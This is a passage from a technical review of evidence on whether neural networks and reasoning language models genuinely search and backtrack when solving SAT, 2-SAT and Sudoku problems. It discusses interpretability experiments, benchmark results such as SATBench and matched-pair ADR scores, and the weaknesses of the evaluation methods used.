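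The network had therefore learned to try every assignment in parallel. It did not backtrack or follow chains of implications, which is the efficient way to solve 2-SAT. Its answer depended on whether some assignment satisfied the clauses, so it was not matching patterns in the sense of this debate either. The debate usually contrasts a solver's search with the use of surface cues, which leaves out this kind of solution.

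The algorithm is also clearly tied to one problem size. To cover every assignment, a network of this kind would need about a thousand such neurons for ten variables and a million for twenty. A small network that fails on larger formulas may be using a correct method but have too few neurons to carry it out.

Palumbo and colleagues tested their account by replacing parts of the network with the values it predicted. Replacing the output of the first layer changed the final answer on about 4% of formulas. Replacing everything up to the 34 neurons changed it on 1.3%, or on 0.3% when they used a simpler description of what each neuron responds to.

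The account was less accurate for individual neurons. It mispredicted at least one of the 34 neurons on about 18% of formulas, and the simpler version did so on 31%. The replacement also worked well only when the researchers set the active neurons to an exaggerated level. Otherwise the answer changed on a quarter of the formulas, or 13% with the simpler version. So the evidence that the network checks assignments is strong, but which neuron does what is known only approximately.

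### Constraint tracking in a Sudoku network

The best evidence on networks trained on traces with backtracking comes from Sudoku, where the solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each digit appears once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. Sudoku is easy to write as a SAT problem, with a variable for each digit in each cell. When a cell has only one possible digit left, that digit is forced, just as a literal is in unit propagation.

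In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a solver's traces from 2.7 million puzzles. The traces included markers for opening a branch and for abandoning a failed one. The network filled in 97.5% of new grids correctly.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a given fact from the activations. From the middle layers onward, the probes could tell perfectly whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box, but they could identify the digit in a particular cell only about 80% of the time. The network thus organized its information around the rules of the puzzle rather than the layout of the grid. The probes could recover this information throughout the trace.

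A probe may find information that the network does not use, so Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited the network's activations. When the network was about to place a digit, they altered the activations as if that digit were already in the cell's row, column and box. The network's top-ranked move changed in about 99% of cases. When they edited the middle layers, the new move was usually still legal on the real board, which suggests that the edit changed specific information about the puzzle rather than just disrupting the network.

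They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that detect forced cells, one or two for each of the 81 cells. On boards with two forced cells, they disabled the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. This lowered the probability of that move by 0.59 on average and hardly changed the score of the other forced move.

*One Model, Two Roles* (2026) studies another kind of network, a recurrent transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. It reports that disrupting part of the attention made each wrong cell break more of the Sudoku rules. In both networks, then, internal processing helps to enforce the constraints.

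The Sudoku network's computation is at least partly search, because it tracks the current state, works out what is forced and acts on the result. But Kniazev and Fijalkow analyzed forced moves and not the decision to abandon a branch, which is the step most in dispute for R1. More than 99% of their traces fit into 250 tokens, and filling the grid takes up to 81 of these, so long searches were rare. They also studied only one network, trained on Sudoku, and do not claim that other networks work the same way.

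### Backtracking inside reasoning models

Research on large language models has mostly examined what makes them write that they are changing course. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They recorded its activations shortly before it backtracked and subtracted the average activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it wrote made it use words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

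Adding a vector computed the same way from the original Llama model's activations on the same texts also made the fine-tuned model backtrack, but it did not make the original model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a signal the original model already had. This fits DeepSeek's explanation that training strengthened abilities already in the base model, although the model in this experiment learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning.

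The signal explains only part of the behavior. It was present in many places where the model did not backtrack and absent in some where it did. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. The main measure counted words, so the experiment does not show whether the model had found a contradiction or which choice it went back to.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing activations along a direction associated with confidence also changes the probability of a backtracking token. This could mean that the model backtracks when it is unsure, whereas a solver backtracks when a clause is false. But a model that detects a false clause should become less confident, so the signal could also be how a detected conflict leads to a revision. Deciding between these readings would require comparing the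 signal just after real conflicts with the signal while the clauses are still satisfiable.

Some models carry out extra steps internally instead of writing them down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that answers multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, it favored one answer for at least three steps and then switched permanently to another. The answer it gave up was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, and it switched to the correct one 52% of the time. This is evidence that the model can revise its answer without writing the revision down, but not yet that it can search in the sense needed for SAT, since it can change its preference among four answers without undoing an assignment or tracking what followed from it.

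Written reasoning can also leave a usable result in a model's hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On Boolean expressions, 47% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 56% in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 17% and 28% on average over all tasks. But evaluating a Boolean expression takes no search, and the answer can only be true or false.

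The studies of small networks show that transformers can learn to track an assignment internally and to backtrack in response to a conflict between clauses, when they train on little else. None of this work shows that a large reasoning model, such as R1 or its successors, does either when it solves a SAT problem.

Researchers could test this with existing methods because R1's parameters are public. In the printed trace where R1 kept variable 3 true after backtracking, for example, they could train a probe to read the value of 3 from R1's activations before and after the backtracking. They could then change the activations so that 3 had no value and check whether R1 still deduced that 2 is false. If the deduction disappeared, R1 would be using an internal record of the assignment. If it remained, R1 might be reading the old value from its own text, or writing the next line without using the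 value.

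## Whether correct answers show that the problem was solved

Most evidence about large models comes from their answers, but a correct "satisfiable" counts the same in a plain accuracy score whether the model searched for a solution, relied on a surface cue or usually answers "satisfiable".

### Accuracy on SATBench

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, gave 22 models 2,100 logic puzzles and no tools. To make each puzzle, they generated a CNF formula and had GPT-4o turn it into a story. In one story, three musicians choose which genres to perform in, and the conditions are:

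1. Carol performs rock.
2. If Bob performs jazz, Alice performs jazz.
3. Alice does not perform jazz.
4. Either Carol does not perform rock or Bob performs jazz.

These conditions cannot all hold. The first and fourth require Bob to perform jazz, the second then requires Alice to do so, and the third forbids it. The models had to end with a verdict, "SAT" or "UNSAT", and support it with an assignment or an explanation.

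The main score depends only on the verdict, and o4-mini had the highest score, 89.4%. The table gives the accuracy of some of the models in percent. The hard puzzles have 31 to 50 conditions.

| Model | Hard, satisfiable | Hard, unsatisfiable | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.4 | 19.6 | 68.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5 | 42.1 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 84.0 |
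| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 | 89.4 |

GPT-4o scored 81.1% on hard satisfiable puzzles and 18.9% on hard unsatisfiable ones. If every response contained a verdict, it answered "satisfiable" 81.1% of the time on both kinds. In that case, although the first score looks respectable by itself, GPT-4o's verdicts gave no information about whether a hard puzzle was satisfiable.

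Wei and colleagues describe o4-mini's score of 65.0% as close to the random baseline of 50%, which assumes guessing by a fair coin flip. A guesser that said "satisfiable" 91.1% of the time would get only 8.9% of the unsatisfiable puzzles right. o4-mini said "satisfiable" on 91.1% of the hard satisfiable puzzles but on at most 35.0% of the hard unsatisfiable ones, so it could clearly tell many of them apart.

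The bias isn't always towards "satisfiable", either. On the hard puzzles, R1 and V3 did better when the answer was "unsatisfiable". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise reports that some models strongly favor "yes" and others "no". It scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on the two kinds of question, so a model that always gives the same answer gets zero. By this measure, R1 would beat o4-mini on the hard SATBench puzzles by 71.4% to 65.0%, although o4-mini's average is slightly higher.

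### Whether a prompt can remove the bias

Wei and colleagues suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because a model may have to rule out every assignment. It is also possible that models don't try to rule them all out. *The Tell-Tale Trace* tested this on Llama 3 70B, an older model without reasoning training. On formulas of intermediate difficulty, the model correctly answered 52.6% of the satisfiable ones, for which it had to give a satisfying assignment, but only 15.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. Nearly all its errors on unsatisfiable formulas were false claims that they were satisfiable.

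The researchers then retested the model on a set of unsatisfiable formulas on which it had scored 13.3%. When asked to try again carefully, it scored 10.0%. It scored 85.0% with a second prompt, which told it to split the problem into cases, follow the forced consequences, look for contradictions, and claim "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment.

This suggests that the model could find many refutations but had not been looking for them. However, the test contained only unsatisfiable formulas, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%, and the last instruction in the prompt encourages that answer. The share of sentences in the traces devoted to finding contradictions also rose, from 6.6% to 11.0%, so some of the gain probably came from better reasoning. Finding out how much would require running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas.

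### Correct verdicts without a witness

Wei and colleagues also checked how the five best models on SATBench supported each correct verdict. The table shows the percentage of puzzles with a correct verdict, and the percentage where the model also gave a valid assignment or an acceptable explanation.

| Model | Satisfiable: verdict | With valid assignment | Unsatisfiable: verdict | With accepted explanation |
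|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 51.9 | 60.7 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0 | 46.1 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.1 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| o4-mini | 95.0 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |

Claude gave no valid assignment for 44% of the puzzles it correctly called satisfiable. The figure for R1 was 17%. The verdicts without a valid assignment probably did not come from a completed search, unless the model misreported what it had found. The same applies to R1's similar gap on random 3-SAT.

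GPT-4o checked the answers, so the figures are less exact than they look. It extracted an assignment from each response and treated any variable the response did not mention as false. Wei and colleagues checked a sample of its judgments and found 93% correct. Most errors occurred when GPT-4o extracted only part of an assignment, which sometimes led it to reject a correct response. A 7% error rate cannot produce Claude's 37-point gap unless Claude's way of writing caused GPT-4o to make unusually many errors.

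The gap is smaller for unsatisfiable puzzles, but the standard for those was different. GPT-4o compared each explanation with a known set of contradictory conditions and accepted it if it "meaningfully reflects" the cause. That is more lenient than checking every clause, but it can also be too strict, since a puzzle may contain several independent contradictions and a model may correctly find one outside the known set. The table is therefore weak evidence that models justify "unsatisfiable" better than "satisfiable".

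When a formula is satisfiable, a program can check the model's answer if the model has to list a value for every variable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses this format and includes an example with 19 variables and 40 clauses. This test gives no credit for answering "satisfiable" without values that satisfy the formula, but it leaves out unsatisfiable formulas.

### Why V3 nearly matched R1

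On SATBench, V3 scored 84.0% and R1 scored 87.5%. Hazra and colleagues had found a far larger difference on random 3-SAT and used it as evidence that reinforcement learning had taught R1 to search. If only R1 can search, V3 should score well below it on a benchmark designed to require search.

Part of the explanation is that Hazra and colleagues required a witness in their main test, whereas SATBench scores the verdict. When the support for the verdict must also be valid, R1's lead grows from 3.5 points to a still modest 9 (76.2% against 67.2%).

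The design of the puzzles may explain more. The average SATBench formula has 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, though some of the variables may appear in no condition. Random 3-SAT formulas with so few clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable. The contradiction in an unsatisfiable SATBench puzzle must therefore come from something other than the number of clauses, such as very short clauses. In the musicians' puzzle, two conditions each fix the value of a variable, and unit propagation from those values settles the puzzle without any guessing.

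If many of the puzzles are like this, a model can solve them by reading carefully and following consequences, with little backtracking. V3 could then do well without being able to search. R1's largest lead is on hard unsatisfiable puzzles, where it scores 83.6% against V3's 74.3%. This fits the explanation because those puzzles are the most likely to need a longer refutation. V3's results still count against any claim that it answers mainly from surface features, since it did well on both kinds of puzzle.

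### Scoring matched pairs

Scoring satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately can reveal a model's bias toward one answer, but it can miss the model's reliance on a cue such as the number of clauses. Zhang and colleagues built their matched pairs to detect both.

In an earlier test of the usual kind, 12 models judged random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables and densities from 3.5 to 5.5. At 3.5, where nearly all the formulas were satisfiable, most models had an accuracy close to 100%. At 5.0 and above, accuracy fell towards zero because most models kept answering "satisfiable". Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as density rose, as the solver's did, but it fell later and more gradually than the solver's.

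The researchers started each pair with an unsatisfiable formula whose density was between 3.5 and 4.0. Large random formulas in this range are usually satisfiable, so guessing from the clause count would give the wrong answer. They then reversed the sign of one literal. If that did not make the formula satisfiable, they tried replacing a literal with another variable, and then deleting a clause. They made 70 pairs for each number of variables.

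This construction also makes lucky guesses less likely. A witness for the edited formula satisfies every clause that the edit didn't change. It must therefore make the original version of the edited clause false, or it would also satisfy the original formula, which has no witness. Making a three-literal clause false fixes the values of three variables, so at most one assignment in eight can be a witness. In the matched pair from the first section, the original clause was (not b or not c), and every witness for the edited formula makes both b and c true.

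Zhang and colleagues score the pairs with the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs in which the model gets both formulas right:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i B_i$$

Here M is the number of pairs. A_i is 1 if the model calls the satisfiable formula in pair i satisfiable, and 0 otherwise. B_i is 1 if it calls the unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and 0 otherwise.

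The ADR is at most the lower of the model's accuracies on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and at least their sum minus 1. If a model gets all the satisfiable formulas right and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones, its overall accuracy is 80% but its ADR is 60%.

A guesser that answers "satisfiable" with probability q, regardless of the formula, has an expected ADR of q(1 − q). The table compares some ways of answering without reading the clauses.

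| Way of answering | Expected accuracy | Expected ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0% |
| Any rule that gives both formulas the same answer | 50% | 0% |
| "Satisfiable" 80% of the time, at random | 50% | 16% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 25% |

With 70 pairs, the coin's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report that models without reasoning training typically fell below 20% from 25 variables upward, which they describe as a collapse of reasoning. These scores are no better than guessing, so they show that the models could not tell the formulas apart at that size. Differences among such scores mostly reflect how strongly each model prefers one answer.

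### GPT-5's scores

With 25 variables, GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79, which is about 55 of the 70 pairs and ten standard errors above the score expected from coin flips. There are over 33 million assignments to 25 variables, too many to write out. Changing one sign in a random formula of about 90 clauses hardly changes how it looks, so it is hard to think of a surface cue that would give this result. GPT-5 must usually have worked out what the clauses imply.

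GPT-5 could have answered "unsatisfiable" after an incomplete search, so the score does not show that it proved the unsatisfiable formulas had no solution. The prompt asked for an assignment with every "satisfiable" verdict, but the ADR doesn't depend on whether the assignment was valid. Zhang and colleagues report, though, that models with a higher ADR gave valid assignments more often.

With 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The ADR must cover only the finished runs, because it could not have exceeded 0.20 if unfinished runs had counted as wrong. If there were again 70 pairs, GPT-5 answered both formulas in at most about 14 of them. Flipping a coin for each answer would give an expected ADR of 0.25, with a standard error of nearly 12 points for 14 pairs, so 0.35 is within one standard error of chance. The finished formulas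 may also have been easier than the rest. The main finding at this size is that GPT-5 usually ran out of time, which could happen whether or not it searches.

On 2-SAT, by contrast, GPT-5's ADR remained high up to 50 variables, the largest size in that test. DeepSeek's reasoning model also did well but dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all the pairs with more than 10. So the number of variables alone does not explain GPT-5's failures on 3-SAT. The need to backtrack may explain them, but 3-SAT formulas near the threshold also have about four times as many clauses per variable as 2-SAT formulas near theirs.

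In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of graph-coloring problems, which ask whether one can color the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. GPT-5's accuracy was 0.77 and its ADR was 0.60. They took the lower ADR as a sign that accuracy had overstated its reasoning.

But the reported scores imply that GPT-5 got 76% of one kind of problem right and 78% of the other. If its errors on the two members of a pair were independent, its ADR would be 0.76 × 0.78, or about 0.59. A model that relied on a cue shared by both members would tend to give them the same answer, so its ADR would be well below that. GPT-5's errors therefore look more like mistakes on individual problems than the effect of a shared cue.

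### The same formulas in another form

Zhang and colleagues also translated their 3-SAT pairs into two other problems. One was vertex cover, which asks whether some set of k points in a graph touches every edge. The other was a packing problem, in which the pieces fit if and only if the formula is satisfiable. A model that understood each version and could search should give the same answer for all three versions of a formula.

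Across all the models, the answers for a formula and its vertex-cover version agreed 75.3% of the time, and the answers for a formula and its packing version agreed 80.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of stable decision rules. But the rule could be a preference for one answer, because a model that always says "yes" agrees with itself every time. Two independent guesses agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², where q is the probability of saying "yes". Guessing "yes" 86% of the time would produce about 75% agreement, and guessing it 89% of the time would produce about 80%. Most of these models strongly favored "satisfiable", so the agreement is poor evidence that they recognized the same problem in two forms.

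The ADR is more informative. With 25 variables, GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 on the formulas to about 0.27 on their vertex-cover versions, which is no better than random guessing. When the models gave different verdicts on a formula and its vertex-cover version, the verdict on the formula was right 73% of the time. For the packing versions, the formula verdict was right in only 53% of such disagreements.

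GPT-5's fall is evidence against GPT-5 having a search ability that works equally well in any notation. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 only matched patterns on the formulas, because the translation makes the problem much longer. In the textbook translation, each variable becomes two points and each clause becomes three. A formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses turns into a graph with 332 points and 589 edges, and the question is whether 213 of those points can cover all the edges. A solver would also have more work unless it recovered the original clauses.

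### Models that answer without working

The weakest part of Zhang and colleagues' study is how they prompted the models. They asked each model to report its verdict, how many decisions it had made and how often it had backtracked. Unlike a solver's counts, the reported numbers did not peak near the phase transition, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the numbers did not reflect an internal backtracking process.

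These decision counts are poor evidence of whether a model searched. A solver counts its decisions automatically, but a model has to estimate the number or make it up, so it might report a wrong number after searching or a plausible one without searching. Counting the decisions in the written traces would have been a better test.

The prompt also told the models to solve the formula step by step but to output only the requested items, "with no extra explanation". This matters little for a reasoning model, which works through the problem before its visible answer. A model such as GPT-4o can only write out its steps in the visible answer, so it may have answered straight away. The gap between the two groups could therefore partly reflect how much they wrote rather than how well they reason.

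*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this effect can be large. It tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem. The SAT problems had 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses. Every formula was satisfiable, and the model had to give an assignment that satisfied it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 100% of these problems, while GPT-4.1 solved 22.9% and GPT-4o solved 21.4%.

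GPT-4.1 wrote only 56 tokens per SAT problem on average, about the length of the answer. The prompt specified the answer format in detail and did not ask for working. If the clauses had three literals, a random assignment would satisfy all of them about 7% of the time with 20 clauses and 51% of the time with five. GPT-4.1's score is therefore roughly what one might expect from informed guessing. o3's perfect score is also only limited evidence of search, since eight variables allow 256 assignments.

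Two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model allow a closer comparison. The version trained to answer directly wrote 56 tokens per SAT problem and solved 19.7%. The version trained to reason wrote nearly 6,000 tokens per problem and solved 47.0%, even though only 56.4% of its responses contained an answer in the required format. About five in six of those answers were correct.

BeyondBench's overall scores do not show this difference. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that "thinking" models hardly improve on their standard versions, citing a gain of 0.2 points for the Qwen3 model across all tasks. But the standard version in that comparison was a third version of the model that already wrote long responses, averaging 4,713 tokens against 4,563 for the thinking version.

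Tools can also hide differences between models. On BeyondBench's hardest set of tasks, which includes SAT, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of GPT-5 and its smallest version changed as follows.

| Model | No tools | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 69.8% |

Without tools, GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems as the small model, but with them it was barely ahead. The main BeyondBench results for GPT-5 include tools, so its perfect score on SAT there is little evidence of whether it can search by itself.

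GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model with a SAT score in BeyondBench or in Zhang and colleagues' study. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so 25 variables may not be the limit for current models. Newer models may still tend to favor one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from July 2026, found extreme preferences for "yes" or "no" among current models, including reasoning models.

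## Whether answers survive changes that leave the logic intact

Matched pairs test whether a model's answer changes when a small edit changes the logic. Experimenters can also change only the presentation, which should leave the answer unchanged. Renaming a formula's variables or reordering its clauses keeps the same satisfying assignments, apart from the new names. A sound search therefore gives the same answer, even if its steps differ.

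Stable answers alone are little evidence that a model searches, since a model that always answers "satisfiable" is perfectly stable. A model that searches should be both stable and right. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, Es-sebbani and colleagues tested this on 2-SAT, where they could control exactly what makes a formula satisfiable or not.

### The implication graph

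A 2-SAT formula's implication graph consists of the implication arrows from the first section, two for each clause. In a small example from Es-sebbani and colleagues, the arrows form a cycle:

x → y → not x → z → x

The clauses behind these arrows are (not x or y), (not y or not x), (x or z) and (not z or x). If x is true, y must be true, which forces x to be false. If x is false, z must be true, which forces x to be true. Neither value works, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Showing this takes both halves of the cycle, because the path from x to "not x" shows only that x must be false. If we delete (not z or x), making x false and z true satisfies the remaining clauses.

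If no variable lies on such a cycle, the formula is satisfiable. Each variable then has a value that does not lead to its opposite, and a solver can choose that value and follow the arrows. This cannot force another variable w to be both true and false, because every arrow from a to b has a matching arrow from "not b" to "not a". If x led to both w and "not w", the path from x to "not w" would have a matching path from w to "not x". Then x would lead to "not x", which contradicts how the solver chose x.

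### Five kinds of formula

Es-sebbani and colleagues wrote five generators:

- Contradiction cycles are unsatisfiable formulas like the one above, but can be much longer.
- Equivalences are satisfiable formulas in which some variables are free and pairs of clauses make every other variable always equal or always opposite to a free one.
- Backbones are satisfiable formulas in which pairs such as (x or w) and (x or not w) force certain values. The remaining clauses use other variables, and their literals are either all negated or all unnegated.
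- Bridges are satisfiable formulas with a group of clauses containing only unnegated literals, another group over different variables containing only negated ones, and a single clause linking the two.
- Copies consist of a formula and a duplicate of it with new variable names.

They tested seven open models with about 15 to 120 billion parameters. For each setting, they generated 10 formulas and put each into six fixed wordings, such as teams, party guests and lit rooms, for a total of 60 prompts. In the team version, a clause becomes "either A is on the Red team or B is on the Blue team". Each model had to say whether the formula was satisfiable and, if it answered yes, give an assignment, which a program checked. Cut-off or unreadable answers counted as wrong.

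The table shows results for the two strongest models, in percent. The contradiction cycles have no witnesses.

| Formulas | GPT-OSS-120B: verdict | Valid witness | Qwen3-Next-80B: verdict | Valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, 5 clauses | 91.7 | – | 100.0 | – |
| Cycles, 20 clauses | 93.3 | – | 96.7 | – |
| Cycles, 50 clauses | 56.7 | – | 81.7 | – |
| Cycles, 100 clauses | 40.0 | – | 76.7 | – |
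| Equivalences, 50 clauses | 100.0 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 8.3 |
| Backbones, 100 clauses | 100.0 | 83.3 | 98.3 | 73.3 |
| Bridges, 100 clauses | 100.0 | 53.3 | 91.7 | 23.3 |
| Bridges, 200 clauses | 73.3 | 23.3 | 93.3 | 16.7 |

### What the decline with size means

A longer cycle takes more steps to refute, so GPT-OSS's fall from 91.7% to 40.0% on the cycles is not a failure of invariance. If the model had a 1% chance of losing track at each arrow, it would complete about 61% of the 50-arrow cycles and 37% of the 100-arrow ones, which is close to its actual scores. On the 20-clause cycles, though, it scored higher than this error rate would predict.

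Across all cycle lengths, GPT-OSS wrongly called 26.4% of the formulas satisfiable, and it made no other kind of error. The prompt asked for an assignment whenever the model called a formula satisfiable, and any assignment it gave for these formulas must have violated a clause. The model would have caught the mistake by checking that assignment against every clause, provided it read the clauses correctly.

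Other models failed differently. Phi-4-reasoning-plus dropped from 95.0% on the shortest cycles to zero at 50 clauses, but nearly half of its responses on cycles contained no readable verdict. Its limit was 16,384 tokens, half that of most other models, and it often reached it, so the drop is weak evidence about whether it was searching.

Failures on the bridge formulas are harder to explain, because these formulas are easy to solve. Apart from the two variables in the linking clause, every variable occurs either only negated or only unnegated, so the pure-literal rule settles almost the whole formula without guessing. Most single errors would also leave the resulting witness valid, because each clause in the two groups usually has two true literals. Yet at 200 clauses, GPT-OSS gave a valid witness for only 23.3% of the prompts. In an equivalence formula, by contrast, one wrong value among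 about 25 tied variables makes the witness invalid, which may partly explain the very low scores on those formulas.

Another result raises doubts about some of the correct "unsatisfiable" verdicts. Es-sebbani and colleagues varied the negation's position in the cycle. At 75 clauses, lopsided cycles, which have one long path and one short one, were easier than balanced cycles, although the effect was not consistent at other sizes. The researchers had expected the long path to make lopsided cycles harder. A full refutation has to follow both paths, and their combined length is the same in either kind of cycle. A model could do better on lopsided cycles by following the short path, meeting a contradiction, and answering "unsatisfiable" without trying the other value. Testing models on satisfiable formulas with one path broken would show whether this happens.

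### Changes of order and wording

Es-sebbani and colleagues compared the generator's own clause order with a random one on four families of problems, using four of the seven models. Clause order affected accuracy on all four families. The effect was weakest on the cycles, but two of the four models already scored close to zero on long cycles, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

The generator lists the clauses of a cycle in the order of its arrows, so a model that reads from top to bottom is following the implications. After shuffling, it has to search for each next clause. Comparing two random orders would be a fairer test, since neither would give the model this help.

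Shuffling improved accuracy on the equivalence formulas. A systematic gain from shuffling is as much a failure of invariance as a loss. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that listing related clauses together can lead a model to settle on a wrong structure early. That explanation is uncertain, because they also report that all the models correctly identified the equivalences in the generator's order.

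Other changes had little effect. The six fixed wordings gave similar accuracy. On the backbone formulas, it made no significant difference whether the remaining clauses were all negated or all unnegated. The position of the linking clause in a bridge formula didn't matter either. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute this to models often restating the problem as an unordered set of constraints before solving it. These results favor the search view, but with 10 formulas per setting, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

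Many individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays about the same. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked eight models whether a conclusion followed from a set of Horn rules. They worded each rule in two ways, one starting with the conditions ("If a and b, then c") and the other with the conclusion. Each model's average accuracy differed by at most two points between the wordings. Yet in 18% to 32% of the pairs, depending on the model, exactly one of the two answers was right. Some of these differences were probably random, because the models can answer the same prompt differently when run again. Es-sebbani and colleagues have six answers for each formula, so they could count how often all six agree, but they report only averages.

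Changing the variable names as well as the order can have a much larger effect on some models. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) found that making both changes to pigeonhole formulas cut Llama 3.3's accuracy by 93 points, though not Llama 4's.

### Stories instead of clauses

Wording had the biggest effect when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story. Accuracy was about 25 points lower than with the fixed wordings at similar sizes, and detective stories were the hardest. Es-sebbani and colleagues think the stories made the clauses harder to extract.

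Some of the stories may also have changed the logic. A language model checked each paragraph by identifying the two characters or objects it was about and what it stated about each. The model did not check that the paragraph meant "at least one of these is true", so a paragraph that meant "both" or "exactly one" could pass. If one clause in a hundred were altered this way, about two in five 50-clause stories would contain at least one altered clause. A model that read such a story perfectly could be marked wrong.

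### Irrelevant clauses and renamed copies

Es-sebbani and colleagues also left the original clauses unchanged and added filler clauses about new variables, which a solver can treat as a separate problem. The filler lowered accuracy on all three satisfiable families tested but had no significant effect on the contradiction cycles.

This difference is consistent with the search view. A witness has to satisfy the filler clauses too, so they add work when the formula is satisfiable. When it is unsatisfiable, the model can ignore them once it has found the contradiction. But the evidence is weak, because two of the four models were again close to zero on cycles of this size.

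In the duplication test, the researchers took 50 clauses of a backbone formula and added a copy with new names. The combined formula was about as hard as 100 different clauses, whether the copy came at the end or was mixed in with the original. The traces rarely showed a model noticing the repetition. A person who noticed it could solve the original 50 clauses and copy the answer.

A model could be searching and still fail to notice a copy, as basic DPLL and CDCL solvers do. The clauses that CDCL learns about one set of variables do not apply to the other. But the models lost more accuracy than solving the same problem twice should explain. On 50-clause backbones, the four models gave valid witnesses 85% of the time on average. If each model solved the two copies independently, it would get both right about 73% of the time on average. On 100 different clauses, which were about as hard as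 the copies, the average was only 50%. Most of the loss came from the two Phi-4 models, which had the smaller token limit.

### Misreading and failed reasoning

A defender of the search view can reply that shuffled clauses and long stories make a formula harder to read and keep track of. A model with a real but limited ability to search would then make more mistakes, just as a person might. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that people draw different conclusions when the same premises come in a different order, and reports a similar effect in most of the language models tested.

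The reply is plausible for the stories, which are longer and less direct than the fixed wordings. It also fits GPT-5's poor results on the vertex-cover versions of SAT formulas. It does not easily explain why shuffling helped on the equivalence formulas, since shuffling moves related clauses further apart, which should make them harder to track.

A network doesn't have to ignore order internally to give a stable answer. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 in different orders and asked for results such as G(F(3)). The more accurate models tended to have more distinct activations for the different orders, although in the hardest setting this link was inconclusive once Tao accounted for model size. This is unsurprising, since a solver also stores each clause at a particular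 place in memory.

To separate misreading from failed reasoning, an experimenter could ask the model to restate the story as a list of clauses and have a program compare the list with the original formula. The model would then solve its own list in a fresh prompt. If the list is wrong but the answer is right for that list, the model misread the story. If the list is right and the answer is wrong, the reasoning failed. A third run, with the original clauses supplied directly, would show how much the story had lowered accuracy.

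Es-sebbani and colleagues say that models can recover the clauses when explicitly asked to, but their validation procedure handles one paragraph at a time. Recovering 50 clauses from a whole story is harder, and they did not report how accuracy changes when a model recovers the clauses before solving.

The fresh prompt matters because a model may repeat a text exactly and still use it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put long stretches of irrelevant text between problems and their questions. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as without the padding, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was only blank space. On another benchmark, GPT-4o's results improved by up to 4% when it recited the relevant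 text and then solved the problem in a new, shorter prompt. These were older models, and the tasks were not SAT problems.

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) scores translation and reasoning separately. Its three tasks are translating sentences into logical formulas, picking out the conclusions that follow from some premises, and constructing counterexamples to invalid arguments. GPT-4o scored 86.3% on picking conclusions but only 10.0% on counterexamples. The arguments in the counterexample task were already in symbols, so misreading English cannot explain the low score. The reasoning model o3 scored at least 95% on all three tasks, but translating one sentence is much easier than extracting a large formula from a story, so this result does not rule out misreading in the harder task. Replacing ordinary words with invented ones such as "tove" made little difference to the models'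 average scores.

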